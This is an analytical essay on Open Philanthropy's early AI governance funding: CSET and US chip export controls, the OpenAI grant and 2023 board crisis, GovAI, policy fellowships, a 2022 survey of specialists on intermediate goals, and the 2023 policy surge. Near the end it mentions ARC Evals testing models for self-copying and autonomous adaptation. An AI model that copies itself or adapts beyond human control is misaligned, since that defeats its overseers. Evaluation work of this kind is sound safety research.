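American policy has since become less consistent. The second Trump administration used some controls as leverage in trade talks. In August 2025 it reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15% of the revenue. Then in November 2026 it closed the loophole on renting, with a rule that the Treasury and the NSC wrote, according to Rhodium Group. Under Biden, the Treasury had objected to the controls more loudly than any other department.

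Four years have answered some factual questions. The main allies were willing to follow, smugglers could move very large numbers of chips, and China could retaliate. Specialists still disagree about whether the controls made an AI catastrophe more or less likely, because they disagree about how soon the greatest danger will come and whether an American lead would make developers more careful. A funder that had waited to see how someone else's controls worked would have learned a good deal but still not known whether to support them.

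### Betting on advisers

In the worked example, the funder builds an organisation first, chooses a goal later, and keeps control of the final decision. Open Philanthropy didn't have that control over CSET. It gave general support, and researchers chose their own topics. Some of them then entered government and helped to carry out what they had recommended. Open Philanthropy could have refused the 2021 grants, but by then the NSC was already planning the controls. Funding CSET had left its researchers to judge whether a policy would do good or harm, and they faced the same uncertainty as the funder.

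Open Philanthropy had feared that the grant might be premature and that it might attract harmful attention to AI. CSET was ready when a new administration wanted ideas, so in that respect the grant was not premature. The worry about attention was better founded. The controls regulated trade in hardware and left American companies free to develop AI as they liked, but they were still a sweeping intervention that grew out of treating AI as a security issue. People who think the controls were wise will conclude that the grant succeeded within four years, while those who think they worsened an arms race will see the harm that Open Philanthropy had described in advance.

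Supporting people on both sides of the argument gave officials access to a wider range of analysis, but it did not protect Open Philanthropy from this risk, because the government could adopt only one policy. CSET's later work does suggest its researchers were willing to look for weaknesses in the controls. Two of them co-wrote *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* for *Foreign Affairs*, and its staff have studied whether devices that report a chip's location would reduce smuggling.

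The influence was also fragile. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the NSC directorate that Chhabra had led, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on policy and licences. One former official compared the result to trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons without physicists. CSET could still produce research, but its former staff no longer held the posts where they had turned it into policy.

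## Other early bets: OpenAI, university research and policy fellowships

Almost two years before it funded CSET, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. It also made much smaller grants to a political scientist who moved to Oxford and to people starting careers in policy. None of this money funded campaigns for legislation, but the OpenAI grant still depended on the funder being right about many things.

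### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) went further and committed $10 million a year for three years in general support. Karnofsky would also join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from the research the money would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) and for early analysis of the policy problems AI might cause.

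Open Philanthropy treated its uncertainty as a reason to make the OpenAI grant. It found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, so rather than bet on one line of research, it preferred to build a close relationship with a leading developer, which might be useful in many situations. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, a forecast that has held up well.

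The funder paid less attention to the chance of doing harm. Beckstead had concluded in 2015 that nobody could tell whether faster progress in AI was good or bad, yet Open Philanthropy did not mention in its published case for the grant that $30 million might speed AI up. Its plans for follow-up were also limited. Before renewing the grant, staff would ask whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did and whether OpenAI's leaders still shared the funder's concerns, but they named no circumstances in which Karnofsky would resign or object in public.

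The grant page disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

### From the grant to the board crisis

It is hard to say what Karnofsky achieved as a director, because most of what a board does is confidential. According to second-hand accounts, one Open Philanthropy researcher thought the seat had led to good changes but could not describe them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky said the seat had let his organisation help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, but he gave no example of a decision it had changed.

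Karnofsky eventually stepped down from the board because his personal ties to Dario and Daniela Amodei became a conflict of interest when they left OpenAI and helped found a competitor, Anthropic. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes reporting that some of the researchers who left had first asked the board, unsuccessfully, to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive.

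Helen Toner, the former Open Philanthropy employee whom CSET had recruited, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. The three years of funding were over by then, though some observers have supposed that Karnofsky suggested her.

Toner later said the board had known little about the company. Testifying in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported similar testimony from another former director, Tasha McCauley. McCauley had hoped that OpenAI's non-profit structure would protect it from investor pressure, but this depended on managers keeping the board informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman was telling the directors.

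In November 2023 Toner, McCauley and two other directors fired Altman. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that after years of innocuous-sounding explanations, all four had concluded that they could not believe him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor. Altman returned within a week, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of the subject.

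Toner and McCauley had lost a fight with Altman, so their accounts of his conduct are not neutral. Musk's lawyers also used their testimony in his case against OpenAI. A jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But nobody disputes that the directors had the legal power to remove Altman as chief executive and could not keep him from returning.

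The two former directors argued in *The Economist*, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, that self-governance like OpenAI's would not be enough even with every advantage, and that governments had to regulate. If they are right, a seat on the board was a poor substitute for the kind of policy that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to support.

Public officials later secured some of the oversight that the board had failed to exercise. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained regular meetings with its board and senior staff, and 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the non-profit kept a 26% stake in the company and a committee with direct power over safety decisions.

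### The dispute over harm

Critics have made two main charges against the grant. One is that it signaled approval of OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suggested that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the laboratory must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later critics added that Open Philanthropy's association with OpenAI encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs there, where some helped make AI more capable.

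The other charge is that the money sped up AI development. The grant was a substantial part of OpenAI's early income. At $10 million a year, it equalled almost a third of the roughly $32 million OpenAI spent in 2017. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion, but Musk, the main early donor, gave only $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU.

The two charges partly conflict. If the money hardly mattered to OpenAI, the grant cannot have sped up its work much, and if the money mattered a lot, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to accept it.

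Defenders of the grant say OpenAI already existed and would have found the money elsewhere. Without the grant, it would most likely have turned to investors before 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm. In that case, Open Philanthropy may even have delayed commercial pressure on OpenAI. Critics answer that AI research consists of expensive experiments with unpredictable results, so more money buys more chances of a breakthrough. They also doubt that OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it could have raised the money on easier terms. That last point is weak, because large early backers of a new organisation often get a seat.

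The whole grant equaled about a year of OpenAI's spending at the 2017 rate. Without it, and if nobody had replaced the money, the company's progress would probably have been delayed by months, unless the grant happened to pay for an experiment that attracted later investors. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 alone, more than 300 times as much. It is harder to put an upper limit on the effect of the endorsement, because nobody knows how many researchers chose their employer partly because of it.

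In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress was bad, all else being equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place. He did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's worse ones. He gave this defence ten months before the board crisis, so he could not consider the most important test of the board seat.

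The crisis is weaker evidence against the 2017 decision than it may appear. After the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave him a real chance of not returning, and if he hadn't, many people would now cite OpenAI's board as a success for non-profit control. Open Philanthropy also picked the right company to worry about years before most governments did. The better criticism is based on what it could have known at the time. It relied on one director with family ties to OpenAI's staff, gave no public sign of having weighed the risk of speeding up AI, and had no published plan for a falling-out.

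### Allan Dafoe and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Four months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $299,320, about a hundredth as much, to Yale University for Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science who studied the global politics of advanced AI. The award dates from July 2017, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. It paid for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and Dafoe's move to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term future.

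In 2018, Open Philanthropy followed this with £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for the same work. Dafoe's group became GovAI, which left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Open Philanthropy also gave it $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field. The support has continued, and Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists two grants totalling almost $3 million.

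In 2020, Muehlhauser gave GovAI's work as his example of research that might show which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. The early results were disappointing by that standard. When he listed the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative, he named OpenAI's and Open Philanthropy's work on the pace of AI progress, CSET's studies of the chip supply chain, and the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, but nothing from GovAI.

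Dafoe argued that such research can be valuable even if nobody uses its conclusions, because the people who do it gain the expertise and contacts to give good advice when a decision arises. GovAI did produce such people. Dafoe went on to Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, another early member, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Di Cooke, a former GovAI research fellow, joined the first class of Open Philanthropy's own policy fellowship.

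The group also proposed ideas that others could adopt, such as the windfall clause. Under this proposal, published in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits. A company can make that promise before anyone knows whether AI should be developed faster or slower, so the idea did not depend on resolving Muehlhauser's hardest disagreements. But it is of limited value to a funder worried about catastrophe, because sharing profits does little to make an AI system safe.

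A few research posts took about three or four years to grow into an institution with its own training programme. CSET became influential faster, but it had far more money and experienced officials from the start.

### Scholarships and fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to enter government and policy work. Its *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* records $593,540 of flexible support in March 2020, with Muehlhauser as the investigator. Some applicants were still waiting to hear whether graduate schools would admit them, so they were probably several years away from advising anyone.

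The Technology Policy Fellowship, which took applications in 2021, was quicker. It offered training and then a full-time placement in Washington. In July 2021 Muehlhauser encouraged readers to apply as one way to follow his advice to build credibility early. He thought the experience might also help them work out the right goals.

Fifteen fellows started in the summer of 2022, according to Open Philanthropy, but few of them worked on AI inside government.

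| Placement | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 2 | 0 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 |

Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, where he supported the Senate's AI caucus. Julia Pan went to a Senate subcommittee on space and science. Lisa Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which made her its first chief AI officer in 2024. The think tanks included Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and CSET, so Open Philanthropy was both funding CSET and supplying it with staff through the fellowship.

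The class cost Open Philanthropy $2,869,940, or about $191,000 a fellow, including grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme. The money spent on the 2020 scholarships would have covered three fellows at that rate. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the award to January 2022.

Open Philanthropy planned a second round for 2023, with renewable placements of 6 or 12 months, but has since closed the programme, according to Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started in 2022, does similar work on a larger scale. In 2023, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Horizon placed fellows for one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks such as RAND. The article also noted that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's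 first funder, had been an early backer of OpenAI, a connection journalists soon criticised.

Horizon received $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The filings also show almost $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. That foundation manages donor-advised funds, so some of its money may have come from the donors behind Good Ventures.

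A fellow in Horizon's 2026 class receives $113,000 a year, plus $15,000 for health care and up to $6,000 for training and moving costs, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. At those rates, the 2023 grant alone would pay for about 88 fellows for one year, not counting the cost of staff and courses.

The number of fellows in post during 2023 can only be estimated. If the first Open Philanthropy class served terms of up to a year, at most 15 were still there in the first half of 2023, apart from renewals, and Horizon was adding its own. The Horizon community had more than 85 fellows and alumni by mid-2025, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so the total in 2023 was probably a few dozen at most, spread across AI, biotechnology and other subjects. TechCongress, an older programme, aimed to place 24 technologists in Congress alone that year,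 according to its *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023). Open Philanthropy's money had added usefully to an existing supply of technical advice in Washington.

### How much each bet required the funder to know

The three kinds of grant depended on different judgments, and stopping them would have undone different amounts of what they had started.

| Bet | What the funder had to get right | What remained if it stopped paying |
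|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leaders' values, a director's influence and the effect of speeding AI up | The endorsement and any research the money had paid for |
| Research at Oxford | The researchers' ability and the choice of questions | Publications and trained researchers |
| Policy careers | The fellows' ability and judgment | People with jobs and contacts of their own |

Open Philanthropy needed to know more for the OpenAI grant than for the others, because it had to judge both how the company would behave and the overall effect of helping it. It could decline to renew the grant after three years, but it couldn't withdraw the approval it had given, and once Karnofsky left OpenAI's board it had no formal say in the company's decisions.

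Dafoe's research needed much less, since it did not commit the funder to any policy. Because the grants lasted a year or two, staff could also look at results before adding money, which they did repeatedly.

A fellow doesn't need a position on whether AI should go faster or slower, because a senator or agency head decides what the fellow works on. This makes it unlikely that one fellow will cause a disaster, but it also limits the good that the funder can expect from any one placement. Open Philanthropy could close its programme without harming the fellows already in post, but it could not redirect them. Some people in the field also thought the approach was wrong even when it worked. Habryka, for example, disliked placing allies in government.

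Open Philanthropy could have used the OpenAI grant money to pay for about 157 fellowship places, at the cost per place of its first class. This suggests that its doubts about policy goals need not have stopped it from starting such a programme earlier. Even a class of fifteen in 2018 would have had five years' experience by 2023. But the comparison does not show that the funder chose badly in 2017, when Dewey was struggling to find anyone with the right mix of skills.

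### The grants nobody writes about

In May 2017, two months before Dafoe's Yale grant, Open Philanthropy gave five times as much to UCLA's law school. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records $1,536,222 for a fellowship, research and meetings on the governance of advanced AI, with Toner as the investigator. Someone guessing in 2017 which grant would lead to a major institution might well have chosen UCLA, though Dafoe's seems an obvious choice in hindsight.

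Muehlhauser's list of grants up to 2020 shows several more to Oxford and none to UCLA. The law school's project may have disappointed, or it may have finished its work and helped people in ways that are hard to trace. The list also includes a 2020 grant to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The grant was for $67,000 to explore possible projects on AI accidents and technological competition, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. If such a grant leads to no further work, its recipients have little reason to publish anything, and outsiders have little to prompt them to ask. A history based on well-known grantees will therefore make early field-building look more reliable than it was.

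Failures at OpenAI were much easier to see, because journalists covered the company closely and former directors testified about it in court. Comparing OpenAI's record with GovAI's is unfair to the OpenAI grant unless we also count the small research grants that produced nothing.

The fellowship's effect on the fellows' careers is similarly hard to measure. Joseph Keller had already held a science policy fellowship at the National Science Foundation and managed federal relations for the American Psychological Association. Jess Rogers had worked on arms control treaties for a national laboratory. Both might have reached influential jobs without Open Philanthropy's help, while the fellowship may have made a much bigger difference to a computer scientist with no contacts in Washington. The best way to find out would be to check how many applicants who narrowly missed a place ended up in government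 anyway.

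## What surveys of specialists show about agreement on goals

Muehlhauser reported in 2021 that specialists hardly agreed on goals, but his evidence was hundreds of hours of private conversation, which nobody else could check. A year later Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities, a research organisation it also supported with grants, to survey specialists on which intermediate goals they would like to see funded. The resulting report, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, came out in March 2023 and cites Muehlhauser's two posts as the reason for the survey.

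### The people and the questions

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it thought were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Some respondents worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI, while others knew a lot about them but did not. Michael Aird, who helped run the survey, discussed the results in mid-2023 on the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. He thought respondents had each spent several hours on their answers.

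According to the best estimates Aird knew of, only about 100 people then worked professionally on AI governance because of such risks, so the survey probably reached most of the field and some people outside it. He called it a semi-expert survey, "to the extent that we have experts". He guessed that the median age in the field was about 26, and he had been teaching school mathematics a little over three years earlier.

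Aird's team listed 53 intermediate goals, each more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but broader than a single project. The team asked respondents to rate, from −3 to +3, how worried or excited they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on each goal for at least five years. As Aird recalled the instructions, respondents were to assume that Open Philanthropy would spend the money as sensibly as usual, but not to treat its interest in a goal as evidence that the goal was good.

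This wording is well suited to testing for strategic clarity because it removes most of the worry that campaigners will be incompetent and leaves the worry about what happens when competent ones succeed. The sums are also large, since funding fifteen goals at $5 million each would cost $75 million a year, about three times what Open Philanthropy granted for AI governance in 2022.

Respondents also judged how likely a fair amount of further research or debate was to change their rating of each goal. Aird's team called this the robustness of an answer. The team also asked for additional goals, the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, the likely date of transformative AI, and the respondent's "theory of victory". A theory of victory was the main plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and achieve lasting good outcomes.

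### What respondents favoured and opposed

Aird named five of the most popular goals on the list:

- better security and monitoring of very large clusters of AI chips around the world
- a stronger belief among people at leading AI companies in democracies that advanced AI poses massive threats
- more US or UK government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination among the leading companies
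- lower odds of war between great powers

The top 15 or so also included government spending on AI safety research, stricter liability for companies whose AI products cause harm, a better database of AI incidents, and a norm against publishing every research result immediately. Aird was surprised by how much interest public advocacy drew, since Karnofsky had treated it as a hazard in 2016. Almost all of these answers predate ChatGPT, so the surge of public attention that followed its release did not cause that interest.

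Respondents disliked the goal of increasing US or UK government spending on AI research and development in general, as well as other goals that would mainly speed up AI. Aird's team had expected this, but included such goals because some people were pursuing them out of concern about existential risk, and Aird wanted to give them a reason to reconsider. One goal that respondents proposed themselves was to slow progress in AI capabilities.

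Beckstead and Muehlhauser had both left open whether AI development should speed up or slow down. The survey suggests that by late 2022 this community leaned against speeding it up, at least when a government would be paying for it. Agreement against a goal is also useful to a funder, because it shows which campaigns to avoid and perhaps which to oppose.

In April 2023, Muehlhauser published a list of policy ideas through Open Philanthropy that overlapped with those the survey's respondents favoured most. He proposed requiring security features on the most advanced chips, tracking where those chips go, and licensing large clusters of them. The survey may not have persuaded him, since he had been discussing goals with many of the same people for years. Events had also helped shape his proposals, as his suggested threshold for which chips to track came from the US government's export controls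 of the previous October.

### Disputed sign, disputed priority and ignorance

Specialists can fail to agree on a goal in three ways, which have different implications for a funder. If half of them think a licensing law would prevent a catastrophe and half think it would cause one, they dispute its **sign**, and a funder that backs the law may do serious harm. If all of them expect the law to help but some would rather spend the money on chip security, they dispute its **priority**, and the worst likely result is a missed opportunity. If most of them have no idea what the law would do, the problem is **ignorance**, which can justify paying for research and justifies waiting if that research is likely to succeed. Only a disputed sign directly supports the caution that Muehlhauser described.

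The dispute over the war-prevention goal is about priority. Aird agreed with respondents that reducing the risk of war between great powers would be good, but he thought extra money would achieve little because the problem is hard and many people already work on it. His argument is not a reason to fear that a grant for preventing war would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

Aird reported a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, apparently meaning the typical spread among people rating the same goal. He took this as a sign of a fair amount of agreement, although he thought the charts of individual answers looked quite spread out. How much of that spread is disagreement over whether to be worried or excited about a goal depends on the goal's average rating. The table assumes that ratings roughly follow a bell curve with this standard deviation, and counts a rating of −1 or lower as worried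 and +1 or higher as excited.

| Average rating of a goal | Worried | Neutral | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 1 | 12% | 23% | 65% |
| 2 | 3% | 10% | 88% |

When a goal's average is 2, specialists disagree almost entirely about its priority, but with an average of 0 and the same standard deviation, as many fear success as welcome it. A funder told only that "experts disagree" could not distinguish the two cases.

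The robustness question gives the best measure of how much respondents didn't know. On average, they rated themselves near the middle of the scale, so they were fairly open to changing their minds. Robustness was lower for some goals, sometimes only because Aird's team had described them vaguely. Respondents' openness to new research gives some support to waiting. But nobody can convert "medium" robustness into a probability, and people who change their minds after a debate do not always end up closer to the truth.

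Specialists can also rate a goal positively and still worry a good deal about harm. Aird stressed that even the popular goals had significant plausible downsides. As Muehlhauser's arithmetic showed, a grant might miss the funding bar even if a hundred specialists all thought its goal was twice as likely to help as to harm and felt a little excited about it. So the survey is evidence against the view that specialists agreed on almost nothing, but it does not show that the funders' fear of harm was misplaced.

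### Agreeing on goals without agreeing on a plan

Respondents differed more about how the arrival of transformative AI could go well as a whole. Drawing on their answers and on wider discussion, Aird described five plans with a substantial following:

- International institutions monitor AI development and stop unsafe projects, much as treaties and inspections have limited the spread of nuclear weapons.
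- The United States, probably with allies, uses its power to the same end, for example through export controls.
- The leading companies make safety a priority, coordinate with one another, and help to turn their best practices into industry standards and then into law.
- One company builds a safe system that is only just capable enough to reduce the danger, perhaps by doing safety research or helping to set up a treaty.
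- Governments, companies and others improve many institutions and safeguards at once and muddle through without a single plan.

Aird's impression was that most specialists would find most of these plans plausible, though some would call a particular plan hopeless or reckless to attempt. He also thought they would differ greatly in how much weight they gave each one.

These differences can lead to disputes about whether an action helps or harms. Aird thought that the October 2022 chip controls probably helped the American plan, because they kept more of the world's AI capability in the West, but probably hurt the international plan by raising tension with China, unless they gave Washington the leverage to bring others into an agreement. Making governments more aware of AI risk might also damage the plan led by companies, if officials intervened too fast and wrote immature practices into law.

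Other goals are useful under several plans. An American-led regime and an international one would both need to track where chips are, which may be why monitoring chip clusters had such strong support among the specialists surveyed. Open Philanthropy could therefore have funded research on tracking chips without first deciding which regime it wanted. It had much better reason to be cautious about goals that help one plan at the expense of another.

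A funder that ranked goals only by their ratings would overlook timing. Aird expected treaties to achieve less than work with companies, but he wanted some people to start on treaties immediately, because companies can change their practices faster than governments can build institutions. If treaties looked hopeless four years later, the work could stop.

### Later surveys

Aird's survey measured opinion only once, so it can't show whether agreement was growing. That would require putting the same questions to a similar group again. In a comment on the announcement, Rethink Priorities mentioned a follow-up "in a year or two" only as a possibility. The later surveys covered different topics and different groups of people.

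The survey that found the most agreement was run in the spring of 2023. GovAI researchers sent 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do to 92 experts from those companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), respondents on average agreed with every statement. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported in *New Survey* that, on average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement. For the five most popular, which included assessing risks before releasing a model and letting outsiders audit it, the figure was 98%.

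Aird's respondents had faced harder questions than GovAI's, about campaigns and government spending that might provoke a rival or speed up a race. GovAI asked about measures such as testing models, which few people worried about AI think would cause a catastrophe. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that the field went from confusion to consensus in six months. The GovAI result does show that a funder in early 2023 could have found demands on companies that specialists agreed on. Some of that agreement was probably older, since several of Aird's respondents had already suggested third-party auditing.

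*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security by importance and tractability. Promising areas included monitoring AI agents and detecting abilities that earlier tests had missed. Such ratings can help a funder choose among research projects, but they measure priority and give little indication of whether an area of research could do harm.

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up. The experts split almost evenly on who would be able to build the most advanced AI, with about 46% expecting a few actors and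 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups.

That split matters for the goals Aird's respondents liked best. Monitoring large clusters and getting the leading companies to coordinate will work much better if only a few actors can build dangerous systems than if dozens can, though the measures may do no harm in either case. Aird's team did not question foreign policy experts, so the comparison cannot show that disagreement grew, but it does suggest that one important fact was still unsettled nearly four years later. Convergence Analysis' *AI governance needs a theory of victory* argued that the field also still needed an overall plan.

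### How much the answers are worth

Rethink Priorities invited people who already took catastrophic risks from AI seriously or at least knew the arguments well. Their agreement is weak evidence of whether industry, most politicians or the Chinese government would go along with a goal. More than half of those invited did not reply, and people willing to spend hours rating goals may have more faith in this kind of planning than those who declined.

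The answers were not independent either, because the field was small and its members read and talked to one another. Aird put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 25%, but said he had not thought about the number much and had based it mostly on other people's views. If many respondents did the same, the 107 answers may reflect the judgment of far fewer people.

Aird's team left most ideas that it thought were bad out of the survey, so respondents probably supported a larger share of the listed goals than they would have of all possible goals. The team also left out field-building, partly because its value seemed too obvious to need a survey. The results therefore cannot show whether Open Philanthropy was right to put so much of its money into field-building.

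Liking a goal is also much easier than approving a grant. Respondents who welcomed better coordination among AI companies, for example, did not have to decide who should organise the meetings or whether the companies might break competition law. Aird did some grantmaking himself, and individual proposals often seemed to him as if they could easily do harm. He was unsure how common this was, but suggested that even a 20% chance would call for careful thought.

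A different survey design could have separated some of these judgments. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European AI experts in two rounds in mid-2024. It asked separately about the desirability, feasibility and importance of proposals, and had the experts explain their answers. The survey covered European AI policy in general, including citizen participation and industrial policy, so the results do not bear directly on catastrophic risk. But a funder could use the same method to find out whether experts rate a goal low because they think it is harmful, unimportant or out of reach.

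Outsiders had little chance to challenge the 2022 results at first, because readers had to request access to the summary and follow rules about sharing it. Aird approved every request, usually within a day, so the survey was easier to see than the private work Muehlhauser had mentioned, but it was still awkward to discuss in public. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, as he explained beneath the announcement by MichaelA (Aird's username) and MaxRa (2023).

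### Why nobody ran the survey earlier

The survey took little time relative to the importance of the decisions it was meant to inform. If respondents spent three hours each, the total was about 320 hours, comparable to the time Muehlhauser alone had spent discussing goals. Similar methods were already in use. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), whose team included a GovAI researcher, had surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers about governance. The community had also surveyed itself about the level of danger, in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, but had not asked which goals to fund.

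The best defence of the delay is that an earlier survey would have had too few specialists to ask, given the shortage Dewey described in 2017, and too few well-developed proposals for them to judge. CSET, whose research on the chip supply chain made it easier to think about controlling AI through hardware, opened only in 2019. In 2017, specialists could have rated "monitor large chip clusters" only as a vague idea. Muehlhauser may also have learned more from long conversations, where he could ask people for their reasons, than he would have from survey ratings.

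That defence is convincing for 2017 but weak for 2020. By then Open Philanthropy was making many more governance grants, and even forty survey replies would have shown which disputes were about harm and which were only about priority. They would also have provided a baseline against which to test Muehlhauser's suspicion in 2021 that consensus was shrinking.

More basic work was missing as well. In mid-2023, Aird's team was still putting together a database of policies that the US government might adopt to reduce AI risk. He found it odd that nobody had made one, and put this down to the field being so small that no one had got round to it. This supports weeatquince's complaint two years earlier that people had not taken simple steps such as listing the possible goals. It also supports Muehlhauser's complaint about the shortage of people, though listing policies is a small job, and a funder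 who needed clarity could have paid someone to do it.

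## How ready the field was when attention surged in 2023

Before ChatGPT, few officials wanted what AI governance specialists had to offer. In the autumn of 2022 AI was "barely on Washington's radar screen", according to the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), and a year later it was one of the hottest technology issues in Congress. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the UK's science and technology department, British ministers called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" and admitted that the speed of progress had surprised them. Officials now needed advice, technical staff and worked-out rules at short notice. Funders had chosen field-building so that these would be ready when a decision arose, and 2023 tested that strategy.

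### The year's events

- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, publishes an open letter. It asks developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months.
- April: The British government announces a taskforce on advanced AI.
- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, explains that he has left Google and is worried about the technology's risks.
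- 16 May: Sam Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies sign it.
- 14 June: The European Parliament adopts its position on the EU's AI Act, including duties for companies that make large general-purpose models.
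- 21 July: Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, for example to let outsiders test their models before release.
- 13 September: Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer holds the first of his AI Insight Forums, which are closed meetings between senators and invited experts.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
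- 8 December: EU negotiators agree on the AI Act.

Campos and Schiff think the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement did most to intensify the debate that spring. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. The statement was among the most effective publicity AI risk had ever received, although Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that such publicity would backfire. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, relied more on other donors, beginning with $10 million from Elon Musk.

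Governments then acted at very different speeds.

| Response | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | About 6 months |
| Executive order | White House strategy work, spring 2023 | Order signed, October 2023 | About 6 months |
| US Congress | Altman's hearing, May 2023 | Senate policy roadmap, May 2024, but no general AI law | 12 months |
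| EU rules for general-purpose models | Commission's draft AI Act, April 2021 | Political agreement, December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |

Even CSET, with its money and experienced staff, took about two years to place people in government. A funder that waited for ChatGPT before creating a similar organisation would have been too late to influence the British and American decisions. Whatever philanthropy contributed to them had to come mostly from people already working on the subject.

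### The British institute

The plan for the taskforce came from inside government. According to TIME, Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who held several public roles, helped design it in spring 2023, based on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and persuaded them to give his government early access to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he asked why they had signed the extinction statement. The meeting was about a week before the statement appeared, so either Sunak already knew about it or someone misremembered what happened.

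People had already thought of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had proposed that governments build their own capacity to monitor AI. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

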